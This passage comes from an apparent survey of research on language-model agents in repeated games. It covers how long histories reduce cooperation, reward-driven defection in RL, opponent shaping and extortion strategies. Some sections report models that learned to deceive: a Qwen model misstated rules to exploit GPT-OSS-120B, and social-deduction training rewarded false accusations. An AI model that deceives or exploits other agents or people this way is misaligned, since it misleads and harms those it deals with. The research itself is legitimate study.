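To separate the effect of the record's content from that of its length, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the most recent ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves in the trust game with these altered records and with ordinary ones.

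| Model | 80 real rounds | Only 2 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 51.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 50.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 45.0 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 |

The prompts in the second and last columns were equally long, so length alone cannot explain the collapse. All five models also cooperated more with the invented rounds than with only two real rounds. A long record of good conduct therefore supported cooperation beyond the effect of removing bad memories, so these figures overstate what an agent would gain from forgetting alone. The benefit shrank as the share of real rounds grew. With 40 real rounds after 40 invented ones, cooperation fell back to about 11% for Gemma and Llama-4-Scout.

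In the traveler's dilemma, the researchers also tried a record that mixed invented rounds of mutual cooperation and mutual defection in proportions based on the original play. When each record ended with two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after a purely cooperative record and 3.1% after the mixed one. Mistral cooperated 52.4% and 28.8% of the time, respectively. Llama-3.3 and Llama-4-Scout almost always cooperated after either record, as they had after the real one.

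In another test, two copies of the same model played each other, with one able to see two past rounds and the other 80. Any difference between them therefore came from how much of their shared past each could see. In the trust game, the copy that saw 80 rounds cooperated less in all five models tested. The gap was largest for Llama-4-Scout, whose cooperation rate was 32.3% with two rounds visible and 4.2% with 80, and smallest for Mistral, at 40.7% and 30.5%.

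Liu and colleagues also conclude that one player who sees a long history can spread distrust through a group of three. GPT-OSS-20B's results fit this conclusion, since its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 47.4% to 28.2% when one of the three players saw a long history. But Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rose from 82.6% to 88.7%, and Gemma's changed little. Three runs are also few for such unstable games. When every player could see 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation averaged 5.2% in the main experiment and 21.2% in the comparison with mixed groups.

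### The part played by written reasoning

The researchers counted words in more than 378,000 samples of the models' reasoning. Words about risk and betrayal were about as frequent with 80 visible rounds as with two, but words about cooperation became less frequent, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers also compared the number of forward-looking terms, such as "future", "signal" and "mutual benefit", with the number of terms such as "risk", "retaliate" and "pattern". With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking terms averaged 50.4% of the combined total in the ten immune combinations and 34.0% in the others.

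This is weak evidence about causes, because some of the words just describe the game. The forward-looking list includes "continue cooperat", which a model is likely to write when everyone has been cooperating. "Consistently" counts as backward-looking even in a sentence about consistent cooperation. A model also adds to the count of cooperative words when it writes that it can no longer trust its partner.

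In a further experiment, the models were prompted to output only their move, without writing out their reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3 cooperated in every round of the trust game, compared with 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. Qwen's cooperation in the traveler's dilemma was 85.2% without reasoning and 8.0% with it. These are the largest gaps in the study. Across all 28 combinations, cooperation with 80 visible rounds was higher without written reasoning in 17, lower in four and the same in seven.

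The decline does not seem to require reasoning, however. When GPT-OSS-20B was told to give only its move in the prisoner's dilemma, its cooperation rate still fell from 96.8% with two visible rounds to 25.3% with 80. Under the same instruction, GPT-OSS-120B's rate fell from 90.6% to 1.6% in the trust game. Both are reasoning models, though, and may have reasoned before answering despite the instruction. Reasoning made Gemma more cooperative in public goods games. With 80 visible rounds, it contributed 53.0% of the time when it reasoned and never when it did not.

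Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral, whose cooperation had declined in all four games, on forward-looking reasoning. They collected reasoning samples from six models playing the public goods game, had Llama-3.3 score how forward-looking each sample was, and trained Mistral on 1,751 of the highest-scoring ones. With 80 visible rounds, Mistral's cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in the public goods game. It also rose in the three games not in the training data: from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma. At some other history lengths, between 12% and 25% of the traveler's dilemma runs still collapsed into defection.

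The selection ignored which move a sample ended with, but 98% of the selected samples ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. It did more than memorize a label, since the cooperative move in the traveler's dilemma is labeled differently than in the training samples. But a general habit of cooperating would carry over to new games just as well. Comparing the model with a copy trained on equally cooperative samples without forward-looking reasoning could show which explanation is right. The tuned model also played only copies of itself, so its near-perfect scores do not show whether it would still defend itself against an exploiter.

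### People with up to four visible rounds

Evolutionary models give conflicting results on whether longer memories favour cooperation. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, tested the question on 368 students in Beijing. The payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma were 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, which are those in *The Memory Curse* divided by 100. The students played in anonymous groups of eight and were randomly paired again each round, so they could not keep track of anyone themselves. The screen showed them what they and their current partner had done in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 meetings with each other.

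Cooperation fell to about 10% when the students could see no history. It was highest, at about 60%, when they could see two past meetings, and significantly lower when they could see four. The students reacted more strongly to past defections than to past cooperation. Pairs with a record of mutual defection found it harder to return to cooperation if they could see two or more meetings than if they could see one. However, longer records made mutual cooperation more stable.

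Ma and colleagues combine these effects in a formula for the probability that one conditional cooperator cooperates with another:

P = (n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L)

*L* is the number of visible meetings and *n* the number in which the partner cooperated. The constants α and σ are about 0.097 and 0.30. If the partner has always cooperated, the first factor is 1 and P rises from 70% with one visible meeting to 99% with four. If the partner has cooperated half the time, P falls from 80% with two visible meetings to 76% with four. The effect of a longer record therefore depends on its contents, as it did when Liu and colleagues replaced the models' records. The formula closely fits the average cooperation rates, but this supports it only modestly because the researchers chose the constants to produce that fit.

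The longest record in this experiment covered four meetings, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond to a record of 80. Its range does overlap with the one in which GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation began to fall. People also forget and simplify what they have seen, while a prompt contains every visible round word for word.

### History in a game without betrayal

More history can help agents whose task is to anticipate each other. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied network effects, where joining becomes more valuable as more others join. Fifty GPT-5 agents predicted how many of them would take part at a given price. An agent that joined received θ + β*N* − *p*, where θ was its own value for taking part, *N* the number of other participants, β the strength of the network effect and *p* the price. In equilibrium, all agents make the same prediction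 and it comes true.

The agents never quite reached that equilibrium, but longer histories brought them closer. With a strong network effect and prices that moved steadily in one direction, their typical error fell from 17.2 participants with the shortest history to 5.0 with the longest. When prices alternated above and below a middle value and gradually approached it, the error fell only from 18.7 to 13.9. This result does not conflict with the memory curse, because no agent in this game could gain by exploiting another. Agents could use the history to make forecasts, but it contained no betrayals to retaliate against.

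### Forgetting and summarising

If old defections keep cooperation from recovering, removing them from the prompt might help. An agent could drop all rounds beyond a certain age, or only old defections that the co-player has since made up for. It could also replace the record with a summary, but the effect would depend on what the summary kept. "The other player has defected in most rounds" would preserve the problem, whereas "the other player has cooperated in the last five rounds" might encourage another attempt. Liu and colleagues did not test selective forgetting or summaries, but they propose both for future research. Their condition with two visible rounds is similar to forgetting, except that those players never had a longer record.

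In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) removed part of the record during a game. Four models (GPT-4o mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash Preview from Google) played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. From round 14, the researchers either deleted the program's defections from the record or showed the models only the last three or seven rounds. None of these changes restored cooperation, which fell by 5.1 percentage points after the deletion, 4.4 with three visible rounds and 7.0 with seven, compared with 5.4 when the record stayed intact.

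Monoli and colleagues suggest that by round 14 the models had settled into a pattern of retaliation that no longer depended on the evidence. But the models' weights did not change during the game, so any such pattern had to come from text still in the prompt, such as their own earlier moves. The test is also limited because the opponent was a program that always defects. Its last three moves were all defections, so shortening the record gave the models no new reason to cooperate, and cooperating would have lowered their scores. A better test would let two copies of a model reach mutual defection with 80 visible rounds, then cut the record to two rounds and see whether they start cooperating again.

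Forgetting also makes an agent easier to exploit. Suppose a co-player defects in every tenth round. A record of 80 rounds contains eight defections at regular intervals, but an agent that sees only the last two rounds usually sees no defections and cannot tell an occasional one from an accident. With the usual payoffs, if the agent forgives every defection, the co-player averages 3.2 points a round and the agent 2.7.

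## What an agent learns from pursuing its own reward

Cutting old rounds from a model's prompt does not undo training on those rounds, because the training has changed the model's weights. Many learning algorithms change the weights by following a gradient. They estimate how the expected reward would change if the probability of an action rose slightly, then raise or lower that probability to increase the expected reward.

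### The gradient in a donation game

The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma with simpler payoffs. Helping costs the helper *c* points and gives the other player *b* points, where *b* is larger than *c*. If agent 1 helps with probability *p* and agent 2 helps with probability *q*, agent 1's average payoff per round is

*bq* − *cp*.

The gradient of this payoff with respect to *p* is −*c*. It does not depend on agent 2's probability *q*, so agent 2's generosity raises agent 1's payoff without giving agent 1 an incentive to help.

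A naive learner improves its own reward as if the other agents were not learning. In this game, each update lowers *p* by *ηc*, where *η* is the learning rate. Suppose *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *η* = 0.05, and two naive learners start by helping half the time. Each earns 0.5 points a round at first. After ten updates, neither ever helps and both earn nothing.

Repeated play can reverse the direction of learning if agent 2 reciprocates. Suppose it helps with probability *s* after agent 1 has refused and with probability *s* + *r* after agent 1 has helped. Over many rounds *q* then equals *s* + *rp*, and agent 1's payoff becomes

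*b*(*s* + *rp*) − *cp* = *bs* + (*br* − *c*)*p*.

The gradient is now *br* − *c*, which is positive when *r* is greater than *c*/*b*. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) derives the same threshold for two agents that each react to the other's last move. Tit-for-tat has *r* = 1, so with the numbers above the gradient is +1 and the same naive learner ends up always helping. A naive learner stops helping agents that always help or never help, because both have *r* = 0.

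Two untrained learners seldom give each other enough reciprocity. If an agent's two probabilities start at random values between 0 and 1, *r* is zero on average and exceeds 1/2 in only one case in eight. The co-player is also learning, so any reciprocity it started with may disappear before it has much effect. Cooperative equilibria exist in the repeated game, but *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) calls them "notoriously hard to converge to" for self-interested learners. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) found that learning can settle on permanent defection more readily than on cooperation, even when agents remember the previous round.

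Agents that each pursue their own reward can learn to cooperate in a large group. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners that started with random strategies and each played all the others. When all had a learning rate of 0.2, the whole population ended up never helping. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat. In both cases the agents soon stopped helping those who had refused them. But in the varied population, the slow learners had barely changed their willingness to return help, and there were enough of them that everyone else got more reward by helping. A model that trains only against copies of itself doesn't meet such slow learners.

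### Early experiments with learning agents

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) studied Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation. After every move, the agent shifts its estimate towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of what comes next. All the Q-learning agents learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. They had more difficulty against another learner, because each agent's behaviour kept changing the problem the other was trying to solve. Agents that could see more past rounds and explored for longer did best.

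Some of these agents had no memory of past rounds, and they always learned to defect, according to Waltman and Kaymak (2006) in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*. But Waltman and Kaymak showed that Q-learners without memory can learn to cooperate, depending on how they explore, even though they cannot punish a defection. An *ε-greedy* agent usually takes the action with the higher estimated value but occasionally picks at random. A *Boltzmann* agent tries an action less often the lower its estimated value is.

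In the limiting case where agents almost never explore and each estimate equals the last payoff from that action, a single agent trying defection is enough to end mutual cooperation. Mutual defection ends only if both agents try cooperating in the same round. Under *ε*-greedy exploration, one agent deviates far more often than both do at once, so the agents mostly defect. Under Boltzmann exploration, agents also deviate less often when the alternative looks worse. They mostly cooperate if R − P is more than twice P − S, where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P is the payoff for mutual defection, and S is the payoff for cooperating with a defector. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, R − P is exactly twice P − S, and in theory the pair cooperates a third of the time.

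In simulations with payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, all 50 pairs of Boltzmann agents were cooperating after 500,000 rounds, but only one of the 50 *ε*-greedy pairs was. With payoffs of 10, 6, 3 and 0, no pair of either kind cooperated at any learning rate.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied games in which cooperating takes many steps rather than a single choice. In *Gathering*, two agents collect apples worth one point each and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other agent. Firing earns no points. Each agent used a neural network to estimate the value of its actions and treated the other agent as part of its surroundings. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful.

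The researchers then matched agents trained under scarcity with agents trained under plenty. When the resulting game was a social dilemma, it usually had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, with the aggressive agents as the defectors. The agents' training histories therefore affected how they treated co-players with different histories.

In *Gathering*, agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. One might expect the opposite from the theory of repeated games. Larger networks also made agents more aggressive in *Gathering*, but more cooperative in a second game, *Wolfpack*. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to which behavior is harder to learn. In *Gathering*, aiming at a rival is harder than picking apples, while in *Wolfpack*, hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

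### Language models trained on their own payoffs

These agents all began without knowledge of social behaviour. Language models have already learned from human writing and often cooperate before any training on games, so they might have been less likely to learn to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (November 2025), using small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

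They used a multi-agent version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method for language models. The model plays the same game *K* times, with the same random events in each copy. For every turn, the algorithm adds up the agent's rewards from that turn onwards, with later rewards counting for less, and subtracts the average of the other *K* − 1 copies:

*A*ₖ = *G*ₖ − (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ *G*ₘ, summed over all *m* ≠ *k*.

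*G*ₖ is the total reward in copy *k*. If it is 30 and the other copies average 20, the advantage *A*ₖ is +10, and training makes the text the model produced in that turn more likely. A negative advantage makes it less likely. The calculation includes neither the co-player's payoff nor the effect on what the co-player learns.

The models played three ten-round games against copies of themselves. The first was the prisoner's dilemma with its usual payoffs, though the prompt did not name the game and labelled the actions A and B. In *Split No-Comm*, two agents divided hats, books and balls that could be worth more to one than to the other. In *Trust-and-Split*, each agent received a secret rock-paper-scissors hand, and the two exchanged messages before stating how many of ten coins they wanted. Each coin was worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. If both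 claimed all ten, they got five each, worth 50 and 5 points, an average of 27.5. Giving every coin to the agent that valued them more would have raised the average to 50, and the roles changed often enough for both to benefit.

In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started with average rewards above the level of mutual defection and drifted down towards it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing into it, while Llama and Gemma started badly and went straight to greedy strategies. The cooperative starting point was therefore clearest in the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest of the three games. In *Trust-and-Split*, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands and then both claimed all the coins.

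Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained with games of random length instead of ten rounds, which suggests that the models had not simply learned that nothing follows the last round. Adding earlier versions of the agent as opponents did not help either. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average reward was then 1.0 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection. These models meet the test for a changed disposition, because training altered their responses to the same prompts.

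Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. Averaged over three training runs, the smaller model began to earn more at the larger one's expense in *Trust-and-Split* after about 50 steps, and the gap kept growing. The smaller model sometimes misstated the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it could claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and used its reasoning for arithmetic. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, produced similar exploitation after about 150 steps.

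The same learning method led to honest messages in self-play and false ones against GPT-OSS-120B. In self-play, both agents were learning to claim everything regardless of what the other wrote, so lying could gain them little. GPT-OSS-120B was fixed and believed false claims, so lying increased the agent's reward, and training made it more likely. These experiments do not show whether GPT-OSS-120B would have been as easy to deceive if it had reasoned for longer.

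### Rewards for winning, reading and persuading

In social deduction games, players with secret roles on opposing sides talk, accuse each other and vote. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues used these games to compare rewards in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (October 2026). They trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters from families including Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek.

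One trained model played with fixed co-players in each of six games. Training was unreliable when the reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In *Werewolf*, where villagers try to find hidden wolves, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and then fell back to 0.38. In *Avalon*, where a hidden evil team tries to sabotage missions, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. A win depends on many messages and votes by several players, so it is hard to tell from the final result which of them helped.

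The Assassin role in *Avalon* was an exception. The Assassin can win at the end by identifying Merlin, a player on the good side, so its reward depends heavily on one inference. Models trained only in this role improved steadily while writing less and less. They wrote only brief agreement during discussions and focused on identifying Merlin. Taking part in the discussion did little to help the Assassin win, although nobody had rewarded silence.

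Rewards for a specific skill worked better. Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for how well it inferred hidden roles, a skill they call social reading. Its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in *Avalon* and from 46% to 65% in *Werewolf*, and it became better at using new evidence as a game went on.

They also trained social influence, the ability to change how others vote. In one task, the model played a Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins with it. The reward depended on getting the other players to vote for an innocent player the model chose, so training favoured successful false accusations. The share of votes going to that player rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B but only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B. When the task was to get a proposed team approved or rejected, all five models improved, by 10.6% to 21.3%. Influence was harder to train than reading in the first task, because a message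 earns a reward only if other players react as intended.

In a final experiment, one model controlled every player on the same side. It was rewarded for reading, influence and useful intermediate events, such as voting out a wolf, but not for winning. Its win rate still rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player *Werewolf* and from near zero to 65–75% in *Avalon*. In nine-player *Werewolf*, the trained good side won 72–96% of games against nine other models playing the wolves.

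This training produced agents that cooperate with their own side and work against the other, as the game requires. The result does not show that the agents would deceive anyone outside such games, though Zhang and colleagues warn that the same skills could be used to manipulate people. They also point out that a reward for persuasion can increase a model's influence without making its claims more accurate.

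### Training on everyone's reward

Perhaps none of this is a fact about reinforcement learning. The designers chose games in which defection pays and rewarded each agent only for its own points, so the agents may simply have learned what they were told to learn. A direct test is to keep the game and the learning method and reward each agent with the sum of all players' points. In the donation game, the sum is

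(*b* − *c*)(*p* + *q*),

and its gradient in *p* is *b* − *c*. This is always positive, so a learner that followed it would end up helping every time.

Experiments confirm the reversal. Lerer and Peysakhovich used it to produce both kinds of behaviour on purpose, training one policy on its own reward and another on the sum of the players' rewards. Piche and colleagues did the same with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in *Trust-and-Split*. The table shows the average points per round over eight training runs.

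| Reward in training | Playing an agent with the same training | Playing an agent with the other training |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5 | 50.6 |
| Sum of both players' points | 49.9 | 17.5 |

The objection is therefore right about these experiments. Reinforcement learning as such does not favour defection, and the agents played greedily because each was rewarded separately in a social dilemma. But the reward alone does not determine the outcome. Agents pursuing their own payoffs cooperated when Waltman and Kaymak changed only how they explored, and when Wolfe and Plotkin changed only the spread of learning rates. A selfish learner also learned to cooperate when Piche and colleagues trained it against fixed agents that reciprocate, which they had made with a method called Advantage Alignment. Selfish rewards can even produce cooperation that nobody intended, as when pricing algorithms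 learn to collude.

An agent trained on summed rewards has no reason to stop helping a co-player that never helps back, because the gradient *b* − *c* stays positive. That is why the cooperative agents in the table earned only 17.5 points against selfish ones. Training on the sum also requires access to the co-player's payoffs, and a developer that trains an agent for sales or votes has little reason to reward it for a competitor's success.

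The four numbers in the table form a prisoner's dilemma between developers. Whatever the other developer does, a developer earns more by training its agent to maximize the agent's own points. The advantage is only 0.7 points if the other agent is cooperative but 10 points if it is selfish, so most of the incentive is to protect against a selfish agent.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's solution was to give one agent both a cooperative and a selfish policy. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and tracks the total its partner has gained by not cooperating. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then returns to cooperating. Under the conditions of their proof, a partner that pursues only its own reward does best by cooperating whenever the agent does.

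## Agents that take account of how others learn

Lerer and Peysakhovich wrote their agent's rules for retaliation and forgiveness by hand. Opponent shaping is an attempt to produce reciprocity through learning instead. A shaper still pursues only its own reward, but it chooses its actions or updates based on how they affect what the co-player learns.

### Anticipating one update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method called LOLA. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the two agents' expected total rewards, and θ₁ and θ₂ the numbers that define their policies. A naive learner follows the gradient ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁. A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is about to make a naive update with learning rate *η*, and maximises the reward it will get after that update. It therefore follows

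∂*V*₁/∂θ₁ + *η* · (∂*V*₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The part after the plus sign is new. The derivative ∂*V*₁/∂θ₂ is how much agent 1 would gain from a change in the co-player's policy, and ∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is how much a change in agent 1's policy would redirect the co-player's learning. According to OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds*, the product of these derivatives measures how one agent can benefit by altering the other's next learning step.

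In a single round of the donation game, the extra term is zero. The co-player's gradient is −*c* whatever agent 1 does, so there is nothing to redirect, and a LOLA agent learns to refuse help just as a naive learner does. In the repeated game, suppose agent 1 helps with probability *s* after the co-player has refused and *s* + *r* after it has helped, while the co-player helps with probability *q* regardless. The co-player's gradient is now *br* − *c*, which agent 1 can raise by reciprocating more. Agent 1's own gradients are

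- for *s*: −*c*
- for *r*: −*cq* + *ηb*(*b* − *rc*).

With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *η* = 0.5, the gradient for *r* is 2 − *r* − *q*, which is positive unless *r* and *q* are both 1. Unconditional help therefore declines while reciprocity grows, until *s* is 0 and *r* is 1. Agent 1 then helps exactly when the co-player helped in the previous round, as in tit-for-tat. With *η* = 0.05, *r* falls whenever the co-player helps more than a fifth of the time, because LOLA includes only the benefit of one small update, not of later ones, and that benefit is smaller than what agent 1 loses by returning help.

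Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

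LOLA needs the co-player's policy parameters, or an estimate of them. In the *Coin Game*, two agents do best overall if each collects only coins of its own colour. LOLA agents picked their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to the co-player's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer them from play. The second derivatives that LOLA uses are also noisy when an agent has to estimate them from samples.

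When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. This can lead to heavy losses in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 point, but both lose 100 if neither swerves. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in this game.

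### Extortion

A shaper that can steer a co-player towards cooperation also has an incentive to seek more than an equal share of the gains. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the co-player does. An extortion strategy sets this relation so that the player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple, χ, of the co-player's gain.

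With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one strategy with χ = 3 cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 if only the co-player defected, 7/26 if only the extortioner defected, and 0 if both did. The table shows the average points per round when the co-player cooperates at a constant rate.

| Co-player cooperates | Extortioner | Co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
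| Half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

In the last row, the extortioner scores 2.73 points more than it would under mutual defection, and the co-player scores 0.91 more, a third of the extortioner's gain. The co-player cannot do better, because cooperating less would lower its score. When χ = 1, the two gains are equal, and *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that the strategy then amounts to tit-for-tat.

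A naive learner follows its own gradient, which always points towards more cooperation when its opponent is an extortioner. A shaper could also teach it to cooperate by playing tit-for-tat, but would earn only 3 points a round, compared with 3.73 from extortion. Training against naive learners therefore rewards a shaper for becoming an extortioner.

Extortion fails when both players use the strategy above, because they will sooner or later defect in the same round, after which neither cooperates again. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes that extortion strategies do not come to dominate evolving populations.

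### Shaping over many updates

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, shapes a co-player without differentiating through the co-player's update. It treats each repeated game as one move in a larger game. The shaper chooses a policy, the two agents play, and the co-player updates its policy with whatever algorithm it uses. The shaper then chooses a policy for the next game. A standard search method adjusts how the shaper chooses policies to increase its total reward over 100 such games. The shaper finds out by trial and error how its co-player learns, so it needs no model of the learning rule. In the prisoner's dilemma the shaper could still see the co-player's current policy, but in the *Coin Game* it saw only past play.

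The table shows the results in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used.

| Co-player | M-FOS agent | Co-player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA agent | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against the naive learner, the M-FOS agent played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between near-extortion and plain defection. The learner's gradient updates were too slow to find the best reply to each new policy, so it scored less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. Ordinary extortion cannot push a player that replies optimally below that score. When Lu and colleagues gave the co-player the best reply to the M-FOS agent's next policy, the agent settled on extortion and scored −0.71.

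The result against LOLA depended on how the researchers optimised the shaper. With a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful candidates, the shaper learned to exploit LOLA, as the table shows. With PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the two agents cooperated and scored about −1.03 and −1.02.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi adapted this approach to language models. They trained two copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open Google model, against each other. One was a naive learner that saw the last round and updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other was a shaper, which also saw a running count of outcomes and updated only after every five games. The shaper's training therefore reflected how its moves affected what the naive learner learned between games.

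In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 point each per round. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and the naive learner earned 0.10. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the naive learner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. The shaper also won almost every round of Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In Chicken, it forced the naive learner to give way.

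Opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time all did about equally badly in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent given a summary of past play, with no change to how it learned, did not exploit its opponent in the same way, so better information alone did not explain the advantage.

The same method could also lead to cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, hunting a stag together earns the most points, but hunting a hare alone is safer. Two naive learners chose hares in 90% of runs, whereas with a shaper in the pair, both players always hunted the stag and scored about 3.96 points each. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper needed different goals to bring about cooperation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed its payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, the naive learner's score rose from 1 to 2.86.

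The experiments used small models that answered with a single letter, so they do not show whether larger models are harder to shape, or what a shaper could do with persuasive messages. But the naive learner's score of 0.10 suggests a risk for any agent that keeps training on its interactions with strangers, because a co-player can influence what it learns without access to its weights.

### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

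Two extortioners with fixed policies end up defecting forever. If both are still learning, they can end up cooperating, because each rewards the other for cooperating more and learns from the rewards it receives. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* demonstrated this with agents that first learned to extort naive learners, then became cooperative when trained against each other.

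The agents needed naive learners in their group to learn to cooperate. In groups made up only of agents that could take others' learning into account, the agents never stopped defecting against each other. None of them could observe a co-player responding, from one game to the next, to how it had been treated, so none discovered that reciprocity is beneficial. When the group also included naive learners, even agents that started by always defecting learned to cooperate.

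This also helps explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent models its co-player as a naive learner that starts from the co-player's current policy. If it looks only a few updates ahead, that learner still behaves much like another shaper, and the two agents come to cooperate. If it looks many updates ahead, the learner has become easy to shape, so both LOLA agents try to extort each other and both earn little.

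These experiments assign the roles of fast learner and slow shaper to different agents. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (February 2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that one agent can play both roles. They trained small neural networks that read the full record of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network could adapt to its co-player during a game through in-context learning, while training slowly changed its weights between games.

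Weis and colleagues trained learning agents that played half their games against another learning agent and half against a co-player with a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of co-player they faced, so they had to infer it from the moves. Agents trained this way ended up cooperating with each other under both learning algorithms tested, one of which was a standard method.

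To find out why, the researchers trained agents in stages:

1. An agent that played only the random fixed strategies learned to identify its co-player during a game and move towards the best reply.
2. The researchers froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion. The frozen agent adapted to whatever treatment it received, so it could be led into cooperating on unfair terms.
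3. Two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other. Each drew more cooperation out of the other within a game, and the weight updates reinforced the change until both were cooperating.

In the mixed training, these effects occur together. Playing against fixed strategies keeps the agents adaptable, which makes them vulnerable to extortion by other learners. The agents put this pressure on each other, which leads them to cooperate.

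The agents learned to defect against each other when training lacked either varied co-players or the need to infer who they were facing. In one test, the agents trained only against another learner and had no reason to learn to adapt during a game. In the other, they kept the varied co-players but were told at the start whom they were facing and, if it was a fixed strategy, its exact probabilities. They no longer needed to infer anything from a co-player's moves, so it had less opportunity to influence them by changing how it played. Because the agents had this information throughout training, the result does not show that identifying co-players would undermine cooperation between agents that have already learned it.

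### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large language models. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived a much cheaper method. They assumed that a co-player chooses an action more often the more reward it expects from it. An agent can then influence the co-player by changing what its actions lead to. The calculation reduces to replacing agent 1's advantage in round *t* with

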